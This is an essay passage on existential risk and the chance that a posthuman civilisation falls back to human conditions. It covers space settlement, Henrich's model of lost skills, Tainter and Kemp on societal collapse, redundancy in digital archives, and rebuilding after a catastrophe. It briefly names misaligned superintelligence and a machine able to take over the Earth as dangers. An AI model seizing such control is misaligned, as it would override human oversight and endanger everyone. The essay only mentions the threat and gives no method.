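Sagan and Ord hope that human wisdom, rather than machines, will reduce the risk. Ord treats humanity as a single agent, still in its adolescence, which could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people did not change much. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would reduce the risk by so much.

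Thorstad tests two of these virtues, unity and patience. Unity would lead governments to consider everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much at stake as any of them. Thorstad thinks a twentyfold increase in concern is far too little. Patience might come from institutions that represent future generations, such as citizens' assemblies or special commissioners. He doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are, especially if it asked for great sacrifices for people in the distant future.

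The twentyfold limit is less damaging than it looks, because it measures how much a government has to lose and leaves out the dangers that exist only because governments are rivals. A united world would have no arms races and no reason for a nuclear first strike, so unity could remove some risks almost entirely. It would do less to reduce the risk from individuals with engineered viruses.

Thorstad also sets a demanding standard, because he asks whether reducing existential risk today is astronomically valuable, and that requires later risk to be extremely low. The claim that risk peaks and then falls requires much less. If greater unity cut the risk from Ord's 1 in 6 by a factor of twenty, it would be about 0.8% per century, and humanity would have even odds of lasting another eight thousand years. But nobody has shown that unity would reduce risk that much. Some economists suggest that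 risk could instead fall because richer societies choose to spend more on safety, which does not depend on people becoming wiser.

### Settling other worlds

Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to spread into space to survive, because an asteroid or comet will eventually threaten any planet. With self-sufficient communities on many worlds, a disaster on one would probably leave the others unharmed. Differences in their societies and values would protect them further, and a mistake on one world could warn the rest. He believed that people could establish bases on Mars within a lifetime without doubling the budgets of the spacefaring nations.

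Bostrom's version requires the colonies to be self-sustaining, since a base that depended on supplies from Earth would fail if Earth did. It also requires disasters to strike the colonies independently. Suppose each of ten worlds has a 10% chance per century of losing all its people, and survivors from other worlds resettle any that falls empty. If the disasters are independent, the chance that all ten worlds die out in the same century is 1 in 10 billion. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that reaches every world, the total risk can't fall below 1%, however many worlds people settle.

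Thorstad argues that the disasters most likely to strike separately are the ones that matter least at present. He cites Ord's estimates for the next century of about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. If settlement eliminated both, Ord's total would fall only from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Parfit's asteroid is an especially weak example. MacAskill puts the risk of a collision at about 1 in 100 million per year and notes that astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide. He adds that many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that people are more numerous, more widespread and better equipped than those mammals.

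Many of the dangers that people create could follow them to other planets. MacAskill names misaligned superintelligence, lasting totalitarianism, powerful doomsday cults and a general acceptance of the wrong moral view. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take over the Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars, or that terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth with a virus would be unable to send it to another planet. The case for settlement is stronger for accidental epidemics. A disease that killed within weeks would become apparent during the months-long voyage to Mars, and the colonists could refuse to let the ship land.

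Ćirković replies that greater distances would help even against deliberate attacks. If nothing travels faster than light, settlements around different stars might have years to prepare, depending on the attacker's speed. An attack from a star four light years away, at a tenth of the speed of light, would take 40 years to arrive, and news of it could arrive 36 years earlier. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about two weeks. Settlements within the solar system would have no such delay to protect them, because light crosses the full width of the asteroid belt in about an hour. A delay also would not help against an idea that people adopt willingly.

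Protection from settling other star systems would also come late. MacAskill thinks people may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving the next ten thousand years would be about 1 in 80 million. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to concentrate on doing so, while the second will almost certainly die. Settlement among the stars could make posthuman civilisation safer, but humanity would need some other protection to survive until then.

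Space technology also brings dangers. A civilisation that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it, and Sagan included this among the threats people have created for themselves. Thorstad adds that some writers expect space settlement to cause wars between worlds. Settlement would also make policing harder. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world was surveillance and governance that reach everyone. But a response from Earth to a crime near the closest star would arrive at least eight years after the crime, because the news and the reply would each take at least four. Distance would slow attacks between settlements, but it would also protect people while they prepared one, unless each settlement had its own trustworthy guardian.

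### Running out of dangerous inventions

Bostrom's last explanation is that people may soon have made most of the possible revolutionary inventions. He writes that if any of them were going to cause an existential disaster, it would have done so by then. This assumes that the number of dangerous technologies is limited, that people will find most of them within several centuries, and that each one does its worst damage early or never.

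Bostrom supports the idea of a limit with his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours determines where the sand piles up first, but it eventually fills the box. The conjecture could be false, because some capabilities might be too difficult to reach and others might never attract the necessary work. Weapons that are never developed do no harm, but one that takes a hundred thousand years to develop is more troubling, because it would arrive long after people had come to feel safe.

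The present speed of growth is some evidence that most inventions will come early. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, output per atom in the galaxy would be 10¹⁹ times today's total world output. Growth must therefore slow down, so people are now moving through the possible inventions unusually fast. He warns that this is a reason to think the next few thousand years are unusual, rather than this century in particular.

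A slower pace of invention would also reduce the risk per century, but not necessarily the total risk. Suppose twenty dangerous inventions remain, and each has a 2% chance of ending civilisation when it is introduced. Civilisation then has about a 67% chance of surviving them all, whether they arrive over 200 years or 20,000.

The assumption that inventions do their damage early is the weakest part of the argument. It holds for transition risks, such as those from an experiment with unknown effects, but not for state risks. More than eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, the American and Russian arsenals are still dangerous, and Ord thinks they probably account for most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons.

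The end of invention would stop the risk from rising, but would not by itself bring it down to zero. Defenders would then face a fixed list of threats. The list would be finite even if, as Sotos feared, a million kinds of attack each needed a separate defence. But no new defences would be invented either. If the laws of nature allow some attack that nobody can block, it would remain possible for ever. Once invention had ended, only better institutions or changes in people's motives could lower the risk further.

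It would also be hard to know that invention was complete. A long period without new dangers might mean that none were left, or only that the next was very difficult to invent. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, shows roughly how slowly confidence should grow. Under this rule, after N centuries without a dangerous invention, the chance of one in the next century is 1/(N + 2). After a hundred such centuries that is about 1%, and the chance that the following hundred will also pass without one is only about 50%.

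Instead of relying on waiting, researchers can work out what the laws of physics allow and so study machines that nobody can yet build. The engineer Eric Drexler named this approach theoretical applied science. Bostrom thinks it is the best method available but does not expect it to settle every case. A superintelligence might do it far better, so success with Bostrom's first explanation would make the third more plausible.

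A civilisation that had invented its last device might still spend decades discovering dangers in the devices it already used. Sagan noted that chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s, but that scientists discovered their threat to the ozone layer only in 1974. Nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, but scientists did not understand until 1983 what a large nuclear war could do to the whole planet.

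### How low the later risk must be

A fall in risk is not enough for a very long future. Ord uses the term existential security for a condition in which the risk is low and stays low. At a constant 1% per century, he points out, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which is only 5% of its past. The chance of survival for lower constant risks is:

| Risk per century | Survival over a million years | Survival over 100 million years | Survival over a billion years |
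|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |

A risk of 1 in 100,000 per century would be more than ten thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. It would allow humanity to outlast most mammal species, which typically survive for about a million years. Yet over 100 million years, extinction would be almost certain, and the Earth should remain habitable for roughly a billion.

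Ord's solution is to keep lowering the risk. If it started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%. He thinks constant effort may be enough to achieve this, because an institution or discovery that makes one century safer can keep protecting later ones. That is plausible for knowledge, which accumulates, but less so for institutions, none of which has lasted close to a million years.

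*What is existential security?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the risk need not fall for ever if the future is finite. If the last stars died in a trillion years and the risk held steady at 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk would be about 1%. But no one could confirm such a figure by observation, because a civilisation with a risk a million times higher would also usually see no disaster for millions of years.

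Thorstad shows how much depends on these later centuries. Assuming a risk of 20% per century during the time of perils, he calculates the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the benefit equals the value of 16 centuries of human life. If the perils last ten centuries instead, the benefit drops to about 3 centuries. If they last two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, it drops to 1.6.

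Over very long periods, natural disasters matter again. Ord's estimate for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is negligible beside 1 in 6. But at the natural rate alone, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another million years and almost no chance of lasting 100 million. Even a civilisation that had dealt with every danger it created would need Sagan's settlements, or some other protection from natural disasters, to survive as long as the Earth remains habitable.

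## The view that advanced technology can be lost

A civilisation could lose its advanced technology, and this is one way a posthuman civilisation might return to human conditions. Most fears and hopes about such technology rest on the assumption that people will keep it once they have it.

One reason to think advanced technology could be lost is that technology is a practice, which can die out even if the books describing it survive. Somebody has to know how to carry out a design, including the tricks that nobody wrote down, and has to obtain materials and tools that depend on other people's skills. Some institution, such as a family, a firm or a government, must also support the work and train successors.

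People use the word "collapse" for three different events. A society may lose a technique, such as a way of writing, and otherwise carry on. A state may fall while its people keep all their crafts. The risk researcher Luke Kemp reports in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that infant mortality in Somalia was 24% lower a decade after the government fell in 1991. A society may also lose a whole level of development and no longer be able to support the population, cities and industries it once had. Only this third kind of collapse would return a posthuman civilisation to the human condition.

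### Techniques that people have lost

Tasmania is the most debated case. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off from the mainland by 200 km of water. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) describes how their tools changed afterwards. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onwards. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' stone tools had become slightly better, but they had only about 24 kinds of tool, while the Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

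The other Tasmanian losses are less certain. Henrich thinks the islanders once made warm clothing, partly because wear on some old bone tools suggests people used them to work skins. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. But the older fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich allows that they may also never have had some other tools they lacked, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers.

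The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who numbered fewer than 200, lost the kayak, the bow and arrow and the fishing spear. Anthropologists often blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people who knew how to make them, but the explorer John Ross had reported in 1818 that the group already had no boats. In the 1860s, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island taught them the lost skills. The first new kayaks resembled those of Baffin Island rather than west Greenland, which is evidence that the knowledge came from the migrants.

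In Bronze Age Greece and Crete, palace officials wrote Greek in a script called Linear B. The surviving clay tablets are almost all administrative records of such things as goods, land and workers. Almost nobody except a small number of palace scribes seems to have used the script, so when the palaces fell, nobody had a reason to teach it. The last tablets date from around 1200 BC, and Greeks outside Cyprus then left no writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

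Roman rule in Britain ended around AD 410. Within a few decades the large potteries had closed, and for nearly three centuries potters in what became England made their pots without a wheel. Builders stopped making bricks and tiles and laying mortared stone, and built in timber instead. Excavators find many mass-produced pots and roof tiles in Roman layers, but no new ones in the layers above. Missionaries from Rome were building masonry churches in Kent by about 600. In the 670s, according to the monk Bede, the abbot Benedict Biscop had to fetch masons and glassmakers from Gaul to build his monastery in Northumbria.

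Industrial societies can lose techniques too. Between 1975 and 1989, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for American nuclear warheads. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. Engineers built a new production line, but the material it produced was faulty. They eventually discovered that the product depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, which modern purification was removing. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records would have left it out. Production succeeded in 2008, after the government had spent an extra $69 million.

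### Henrich's model of lost skills

Henrich uses a mathematical model to explain why isolation might have led Tasmanians to lose their more difficult skills. In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually high values. In this distribution, *a* is how far the most common result falls below the skill being copied, and *b* measures how widely the results vary.

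If N people have skills that follow this distribution, the best of them is on average b × ln N above the mean. The most common result among that person's pupils is *a* lower, but the few outstanding pupils raise the pupils' average by 0.577b. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many people, which makes an excellent teacher easier to find. Skill declines when the number of people, N, is below e^(a/b − 0.577), so the ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to keep. The critical number is about 1,000 people if a/b is 7.5 and about 4,500 if it is 9.

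Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and older people and assumes men and women learned different skills, which gives about 800 learners for each skill. The table compares these 800 learners with a hypothetical network of 4,000 learners before the sea rose.

| Difficulty of the skill (a/b) | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
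|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +2.9b | +1.3b |
| 7.5 | about 1,000 | +1.4b | −0.2b |
| 9 | about 4,500 | −0.1b | −1.7b |

The same fall in numbers only slows improvement in the easiest skill, but turns improvement into decline in the middle one. This would explain how Tasmanians could make better stone tools while losing other techniques. Greater variation among learners (a larger *b*) helps because it produces more lucky successes for the next generation to copy. Henrich had no measurements of *a* or *b* and hoped experimental archaeologists would supply them. Without these measurements, the model can show how a loss might happen but cannot predict which skills a particular people will lose.

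Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the trouble in their cool, wet climate. In reply, Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder but otherwise similar. People there had nets, bows, sewn clothing and bark canoes with paddles, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

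### Objections to the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that Tasmania does not fit Henrich's model, in which the hardest skills should disappear first. In their view, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The islanders kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make.

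The same critics say that the model assumes an unrealistic kind of learning, because children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In the critics' simulations, population and skill are not linked if people learn only from parents or copy whatever is most common. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If a proportion *p* of learning is from the best person and the rest is from parents, the change per generation becomes *p* times as large, but the critical number of learners stays the same. Population stops mattering only if *p* is zero, and they cite Aka foragers in central Africa, who learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. The algebra is correct, but a small *p* makes losses very slow. If *p* were 5%, a decline that would take 500 years when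 everyone learns from the best person would take 10,000.

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, discusses Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that Henrich's result may depend on using a Gumbel curve, which has a much thicker upper tail than the ordinary bell curve. When a population grows from 1,000 to 10,000, its best member improves by about 1.8 standard deviations on a Gumbel curve but only about 0.6 on a bell curve. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population mattered much less when they defined complexity as the economist Herbert Simon did, based on how far the parts of a thing depend on one another.

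The anthropologist Dwight Read, a longtime critic of the model, concludes that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor data on fishing tools from Oceania support it (Read 2012). *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites his work for the point that small populations can keep very complex technologies. The Angmagsalik of east Greenland, for example, numbered only about 400 when a Danish expedition reached them in 1884, but had one of the most elaborate hunting toolkits anthropologists have catalogued. Read and Andersson add in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the model would need implausibly high levels of skill to work as its supporters claim.

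Henrich and colleagues answer that N is the number of people who share knowledge, which can be much larger than the local population. A simulation in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* gives this some support, since contact between camps preserved complex culture even where there were few people. But researchers need to measure contact separately from tool complexity, because if they estimate N only after seeing how complex the tools are, no small group with complex tools could ever count against the model.

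Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages. Two found that population size mattered and six did not. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more varied and complex tools, although Mark Collard later co-wrote the critique with Vaesen. Experimental results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew further over successive rounds when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four, perhaps because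 they had too much to remember.

Henrich and colleagues left the evidence from Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. That is a fair defence of the general theory. But Tasmania is the main example of a whole people whose technology became simpler over thousands of years, so doubts about the Tasmanian evidence weaken the historical case that isolation can cause such a loss.

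Whether a large civilisation keeps a technique depends more on how many people practise it than on the total population. Greece had far more than 4,500 inhabitants when it lost Linear B, and the United States had about 280 million in 2000, when hardly anyone knew how to make Fogbank. Specialists can master harder tasks because they practise them more, as Vaesen and colleagues note, but specialisation also leaves fewer people who know each task. A posthuman civilisation of a trillion people might still depend on skills that only a few hundred people had.

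### Tainter and Kemp on why societies collapse

Specialists need a society that can support them. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered an explanation of why that support might fail. As Bostrom summarises the argument, societies become more complex to secure food, energy and other resources. They add officials, roads, armies and colonies, each of which uses resources. Eventually the benefits of further complexity no longer justify the resources it uses, and a society that cannot cut back faces collapse.

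Suppose each new layer of government uses 10 units of grain a year, and that successive layers bring in 30, 18, 11 and 7 units. With three layers the society has a surplus of 29 units, and with four it has only 26. It could survive a drought that destroyed 28 units with three layers but not with four. The drought would look like the cause of the collapse, although the society could have survived it before adding the fourth layer.

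Tainter's account helps explain why a society may fall to a shock of a kind it has survived before. However, the returns on complexity are hard to measure, and a historian who already knows that an empire fell can easily find spending on officials that seems to explain the fall. The eastern half of the Roman Empire also had heavy taxes and a large bureaucracy, but it outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. A society can sometimes raise its returns again by finding a new source of energy, as Britain did with coal.

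Kemp's explanation emphasises domination more than cost. He uses "Goliath" for a collection of hierarchies in which some people control others' labour and energy, mainly through authority and violence. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, reports his finding that signs of growing inequality preceded almost every collapse. In his account, competition for status and wealth weakens a society until a rebellion, a change in climate or some other shock brings it down. To show that inequality caused these collapses, we would also need to know how often it grew without one following.

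Kemp assembled data on more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years. The average state lasted 326 years, while the average empire of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. According to Wismayer, the risk that a state will end rises for about its first 200 years and then stays high. But this risk applies to governments, and Kemp says that most states ended without a societal collapse, which he defines as a rapid and lasting breakdown of government, the economy and population together.

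He also argues that ordinary people often gained when a state fell. After the Old Kingdom of Egypt broke up, around 2180 BC, non-elite tombs became richer and more common. Wismayer reports that by the end of the Western Roman Empire people were eight centimetres shorter than expected from earlier trends, and that people around the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. The surviving laments about collapse come mostly from the rich, who had the most to lose.

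People whose diet improved after a collapse may still have lost technology, and Kemp lists the abandonment of writing and the loss of some technologies among the possible harms of collapse. The effects also varied greatly from place to place. Kemp writes that a woman born in Britain in 360 could have grown up in a prosperous market town and lived to see a country without large towns or currency, while an aristocrat in southern France would have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

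### Whether interdependence makes total loss likelier

Kemp thinks the next collapse would be worse because the world now forms a single "Global Goliath". According to his publisher, Penguin, he believes a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". Tainter had also argued that modern states could only collapse together, because neighbours would support or take over any state that began to collapse alone.

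People today also have more to lose from a collapse. Wismayer describes Kemp's image of a "rungless ladder", on which climbing higher makes the fall worse. Kemp calculates that the average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including food, fuel and electricity, while a European hunter-gatherer in the last ice age used about 4,000. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. More than half of all people live in cities, which past collapses tended to hit harder than the countryside.

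Advanced technology is easier to lose when regions divide the work of making it than when each region can do all of it. Suppose each of four regions has an independent 10% chance per century of a breakdown that stops its industry. If each can make a product by itself, the chance that all four stop in the same century is 1 in 10,000. If each makes a part that the others cannot, any one breakdown stops production everywhere, and the chance of at least one is about 34%. Advanced computer chips are closer to the second case. In the mid-2020s, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sold the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it relied on Zeiss in Germany for their mirrors.

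But an interruption does not immediately destroy a technique. A factory that lacks a part for a year still has its engineers, who can look for a substitute. The Fogbank process became unusable after about eleven years without production, during which the staff left and the government dismantled the plant. Interdependence could destroy a technique completely only if a breakdown lasted long enough everywhere for people to forget the technique and for their records to become useless or disappear.

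The connections that spread a breakdown also help preserve knowledge. They allow one region to send food, spare parts or teachers to another, and in Henrich's model they increase the number of people from whom anyone can learn. The Polar Inuit went without kayaks while they had no contact with people who could make them. Interdependence therefore makes it more likely that many industries will stop at once, but less likely that the world will lose a technique because one region has forgotten it. Recovery is a separate question, and Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survived but could never rebuild from.

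### Whether it matters that every known collapse was local

The historical record supports Bostrom's point that every known collapse was local. Around 1200 BC, a network of states from Greece to Mesopotamia collapsed within a century, according to Kemp, but Egypt and Assyria survived in weaker form and China was unaffected. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population in fifty years and was later abandoned. Nobody rebuilt it, but much of its culture survived in other Native American communities.

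However, the record could hardly have included a global collapse, because until a few centuries ago no society had connections all over the world. Hundreds of local collapses are good evidence about how states fall, but not about how likely a worldwide industrial economy is to fall, because there has been only one and it is less than two centuries old. Laplace's rule would put the chance of its collapse in the next century at about 1 in 4, but that figure mostly reflects how little experience anyone has of such economies.

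Outsiders also brought back the lost technology in several of the best-documented cases. Greeks learned to write again from the Phoenicians, builders in England relearned masonry from Rome and Gaul, and the Polar Inuit got their kayaks back from Baffin Island. Tasmanians had no such neighbours and still had no bone tools when Europeans arrived, more than 3,000 years after the last ones in the archaeological record. A civilisation that covered the whole world would also have no outsiders to learn from. But it would have written records and far more people than Tasmania had, and the engineers who remade Fogbank did so without outside teachers.

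All of these losses were much smaller than a return from posthumanity would be. People in fifth-century Britain stopped using the potter's wheel and mortared stone, but they still farmed, worked iron and wove cloth. Even a civilisation that was posthuman only because people lived for 600 years would probably not return to human conditions by losing a single technique. If its medicine consisted of many separate treatments, forgetting one might shorten lives by only a few years.

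## The view that a posthuman civilisation would rarely fall back

Bostrom suggests that the yearly chance of reversion will decline, and the only reasons he offers are those he gave for expecting extinction risk to fall: superintelligent foresight, the settlement of other worlds and a shrinking stock of dangerous inventions.

Settlement is the most persuasive of these when applied to reversion. If ten worlds are posthuman, the civilisation as a whole reverts only if all ten do, and any world that keeps its technology can teach the others, as migrants from Baffin Island taught the Polar Inuit. But it takes less damage to end posthuman conditions than to kill everyone. A colony that grows its own food may still import its computer chips and medicines, and so could outlive the Earth as a human society but not as a posthuman one. To prevent reversion, Bostrom's colonies would therefore have to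 maintain posthuman conditions without imports, which is much harder than surviving without them.

A superintelligence could warn of shortages and neglected skills as well as of weapons. However, it is part of the technology it would protect, so if the machines running it failed, the civilisation would lose that protection just when it was needed. Having no dangerous inventions left to discover would help least to prevent a return to human conditions, because people can lose technology through neglect or shortage without inventing anything new.

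Another argument, which Bostrom does not make, is that a disaster that ends posthuman conditions but spares humanity must do a great deal of damage and then stop. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that introduces two calculators of humanity's prospects, assumes that a civilisation on several planets never falls straight to industrial or preindustrial technology, because that would take "an extremely precise level of destruction". This assumption is reasonable for a sudden disaster that hits several planets at once, but less so for a slow decline, which could stop at any level.

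### Digital copies and lasting institutions

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, give a different reason to expect stability. They ask how long an institution run by artificial general intelligence (machines that can do any mental work people can) could pursue the same goals. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and pass on their aims imperfectly. A digital mind need not age, and its operators could store its exact state, copy it and compare the copies. They could also restart an early version to check whether later ones still understood the founding aims the same way. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it had enough power to defend itself.

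The argument depends on redundancy. Suppose custodians keep ten copies of an archive, each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the custodians replace lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰, so the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1 in 100 million. Error-correcting codes protect against smaller faults within each copy by adding extra digits that let a computer detect and repair damaged ones.

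Exact copying would also remove the cause of decline in Henrich's model, where people lose skills because most pupils fall short of their teacher. Bostrom notes that a copy of an uploaded mind would have all the original's skills from the start, and that making one might take only minutes. A single expert with backups would be enough for a civilisation of uploads to keep a difficult skill, without thousands of learners.

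However, a stable institution does not guarantee a stable posthuman condition. An institution devoted to keeping people alive for 600 years might prevent reversion for as long as it lasted, but an equally durable one with other goals could let the medicine lapse.

### How the copies could fail together

The archive calculation assumes that copies perish independently. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fault that ruins every copy, the archive will last about 100,000 years on average, however many copies there are. Software is prone to such faults because identical copies have identical flaws. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Technicians used unaffected computers to help get most of them running again in about a week. They would have no working computers to help with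 the repair if a fault reached every machine.

Bostrom cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety mechanisms often backfire because they make a system more complicated and so give it new ways to fail. If every copy runs the same error-correcting program, a fault in that program could affect them all. Custodians could reduce the danger by keeping copies in different formats on machines of different designs, though this would cost more.

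Digital records also need machines to read them, and machines wear out. Nell Watson, in *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront*, warns that much of today's knowledge exists only in people's memories or on media that survivors of a collapse could not use. She thinks permanently losing this knowledge is more likely than an existential catastrophe of the usual kind, and recommends stockpiling documents from several generations of technology. A posthuman archive would need a constant supply of new chips and drives. If only one company could make an essential part, as with today's most advanced chip-printing machines, the archive would depend on that company.

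Reliable machines may also lead people to let their skills lapse. After a thousand years of automated surgery and chip-making, perhaps nobody could do either, and the only instructions for restarting the machines might be on the machines themselves. People can't always recover a lost skill by studying finished examples. Roman concrete buildings stood for centuries while builders had mostly forgotten how to make concrete.

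Any of these failures would end a posthuman condition only if it reached everywhere and lasted until the spare machines had broken down and the remaining experts had died. Short interruptions are therefore much more likely than permanent loss. Nobody knows how much more likely, because no society has yet relied on digital storage for even a century.

### What a civilisation would have to lose

A civilisation remains posthuman as long as it meets at least one of Bostrom's six criteria, so how easily it could lose that status depends on which criteria it meets and how it meets them.

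| Criterion | What would have to fail |
|---|---|
| More than 1 trillion persons | The supply of food, energy and living space or, for uploads, of computers. Low birth rates could also bring the number down while all the technology still worked. |
| Life expectancy above 500 years | Medicine, peace or public safety, badly enough to keep the death rate above about 0.2% a year. |
| Cognitive capacities far above today's maximum | The drugs, implants or computers that provide them. If people inherited the capacities, the altered genes would have to become uncommon. |
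| Near-complete control of sensory input | The devices that most people use, or their power supply. |
| Psychological suffering rare | The treatments that prevent it, or the conditions of life that make it rare. |
| A comparably profound change | Whatever sustains the change, such as a worldwide system of surveillance. |

Control of sensory input would probably be lost first in a disaster, because most people would need working devices most of the time. Suffering might not stay rare much longer, since the disaster would cause grief and fear. Inherited changes could last the longest. A people with greatly improved genes for intelligence could lose every factory and go back to ploughing with oxen, yet still count as posthuman by the list. Inherited resistance to ageing would give less protection against a return to human conditions. If hunger, infection and accidents killed 1% of people every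 year, even people who never aged would live for only about a century on average.

A civilisation that stops meeting one criterion can remain posthuman if it meets others by separate means. Suppose it meets three, each has a 5% chance of failing in any century, and people restore any that fail before the next century begins. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same century only once in 8,000 centuries on average. In a civilisation of uploads, however, population, lifespan and control of the senses would all depend on the same computers, so the chance of losing all three in a century could be close to 5%. A civilisation that met only two criteria, one through medicine and the other through inherited genes, might be safer, because two independent failures would occur in the same century only once in 400 centuries on average.

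### Whether survivors could rebuild

If a civilisation lost everything on the list, its descendants might become posthuman again. Nobody can study recovery from a posthuman collapse, so researchers have asked how people would recover if today's civilisation collapsed.

Enough people would probably survive to begin rebuilding. Bostrom imagines a pandemic that kills everyone it infects, and points out that groups who isolated themselves in time could survive even if 95% of humanity died. There would be about 400 million survivors, twice his estimate of the population in the year 1. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez suggests in an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, 300 people would have eight billion descendants after about 1,700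 years. In Henrich's model, though, 300 people are too few to keep their more difficult skills.

In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers survivors whose descendants have fallen back to hunting and gathering. She published it more than two years later with a warning that some of it was probably wrong. She expects small groups to lose skills as Henrich describes, especially skills learned by practice. But these people would have books. She counts about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. Survivors could also take apart old engines and generators to see how they worked.

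Farming would probably return if the climate allowed it. People in several parts of the world began to farm independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that discovering it does not take much luck. Seed vaults would provide crops, and books would explain crop rotation and fertiliser. In the past, farmers who grew barely enough to live on could not risk a harvest on an experiment, which may have slowed progress. The stored seeds and books could help people to escape this trap.

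Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill's notes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022) put the temperatures that kill the main food crops at between 40 and 50°C. Even with 15°C of warming, he writes, only some places in the tropics would pass those limits, and only for part of the year, while North America, Europe and China would stay below them. This suggests that farming would still be possible, but it could still become harder, because temperatures that do not kill crops can reduce harvests.

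### Depleted fuels and ores

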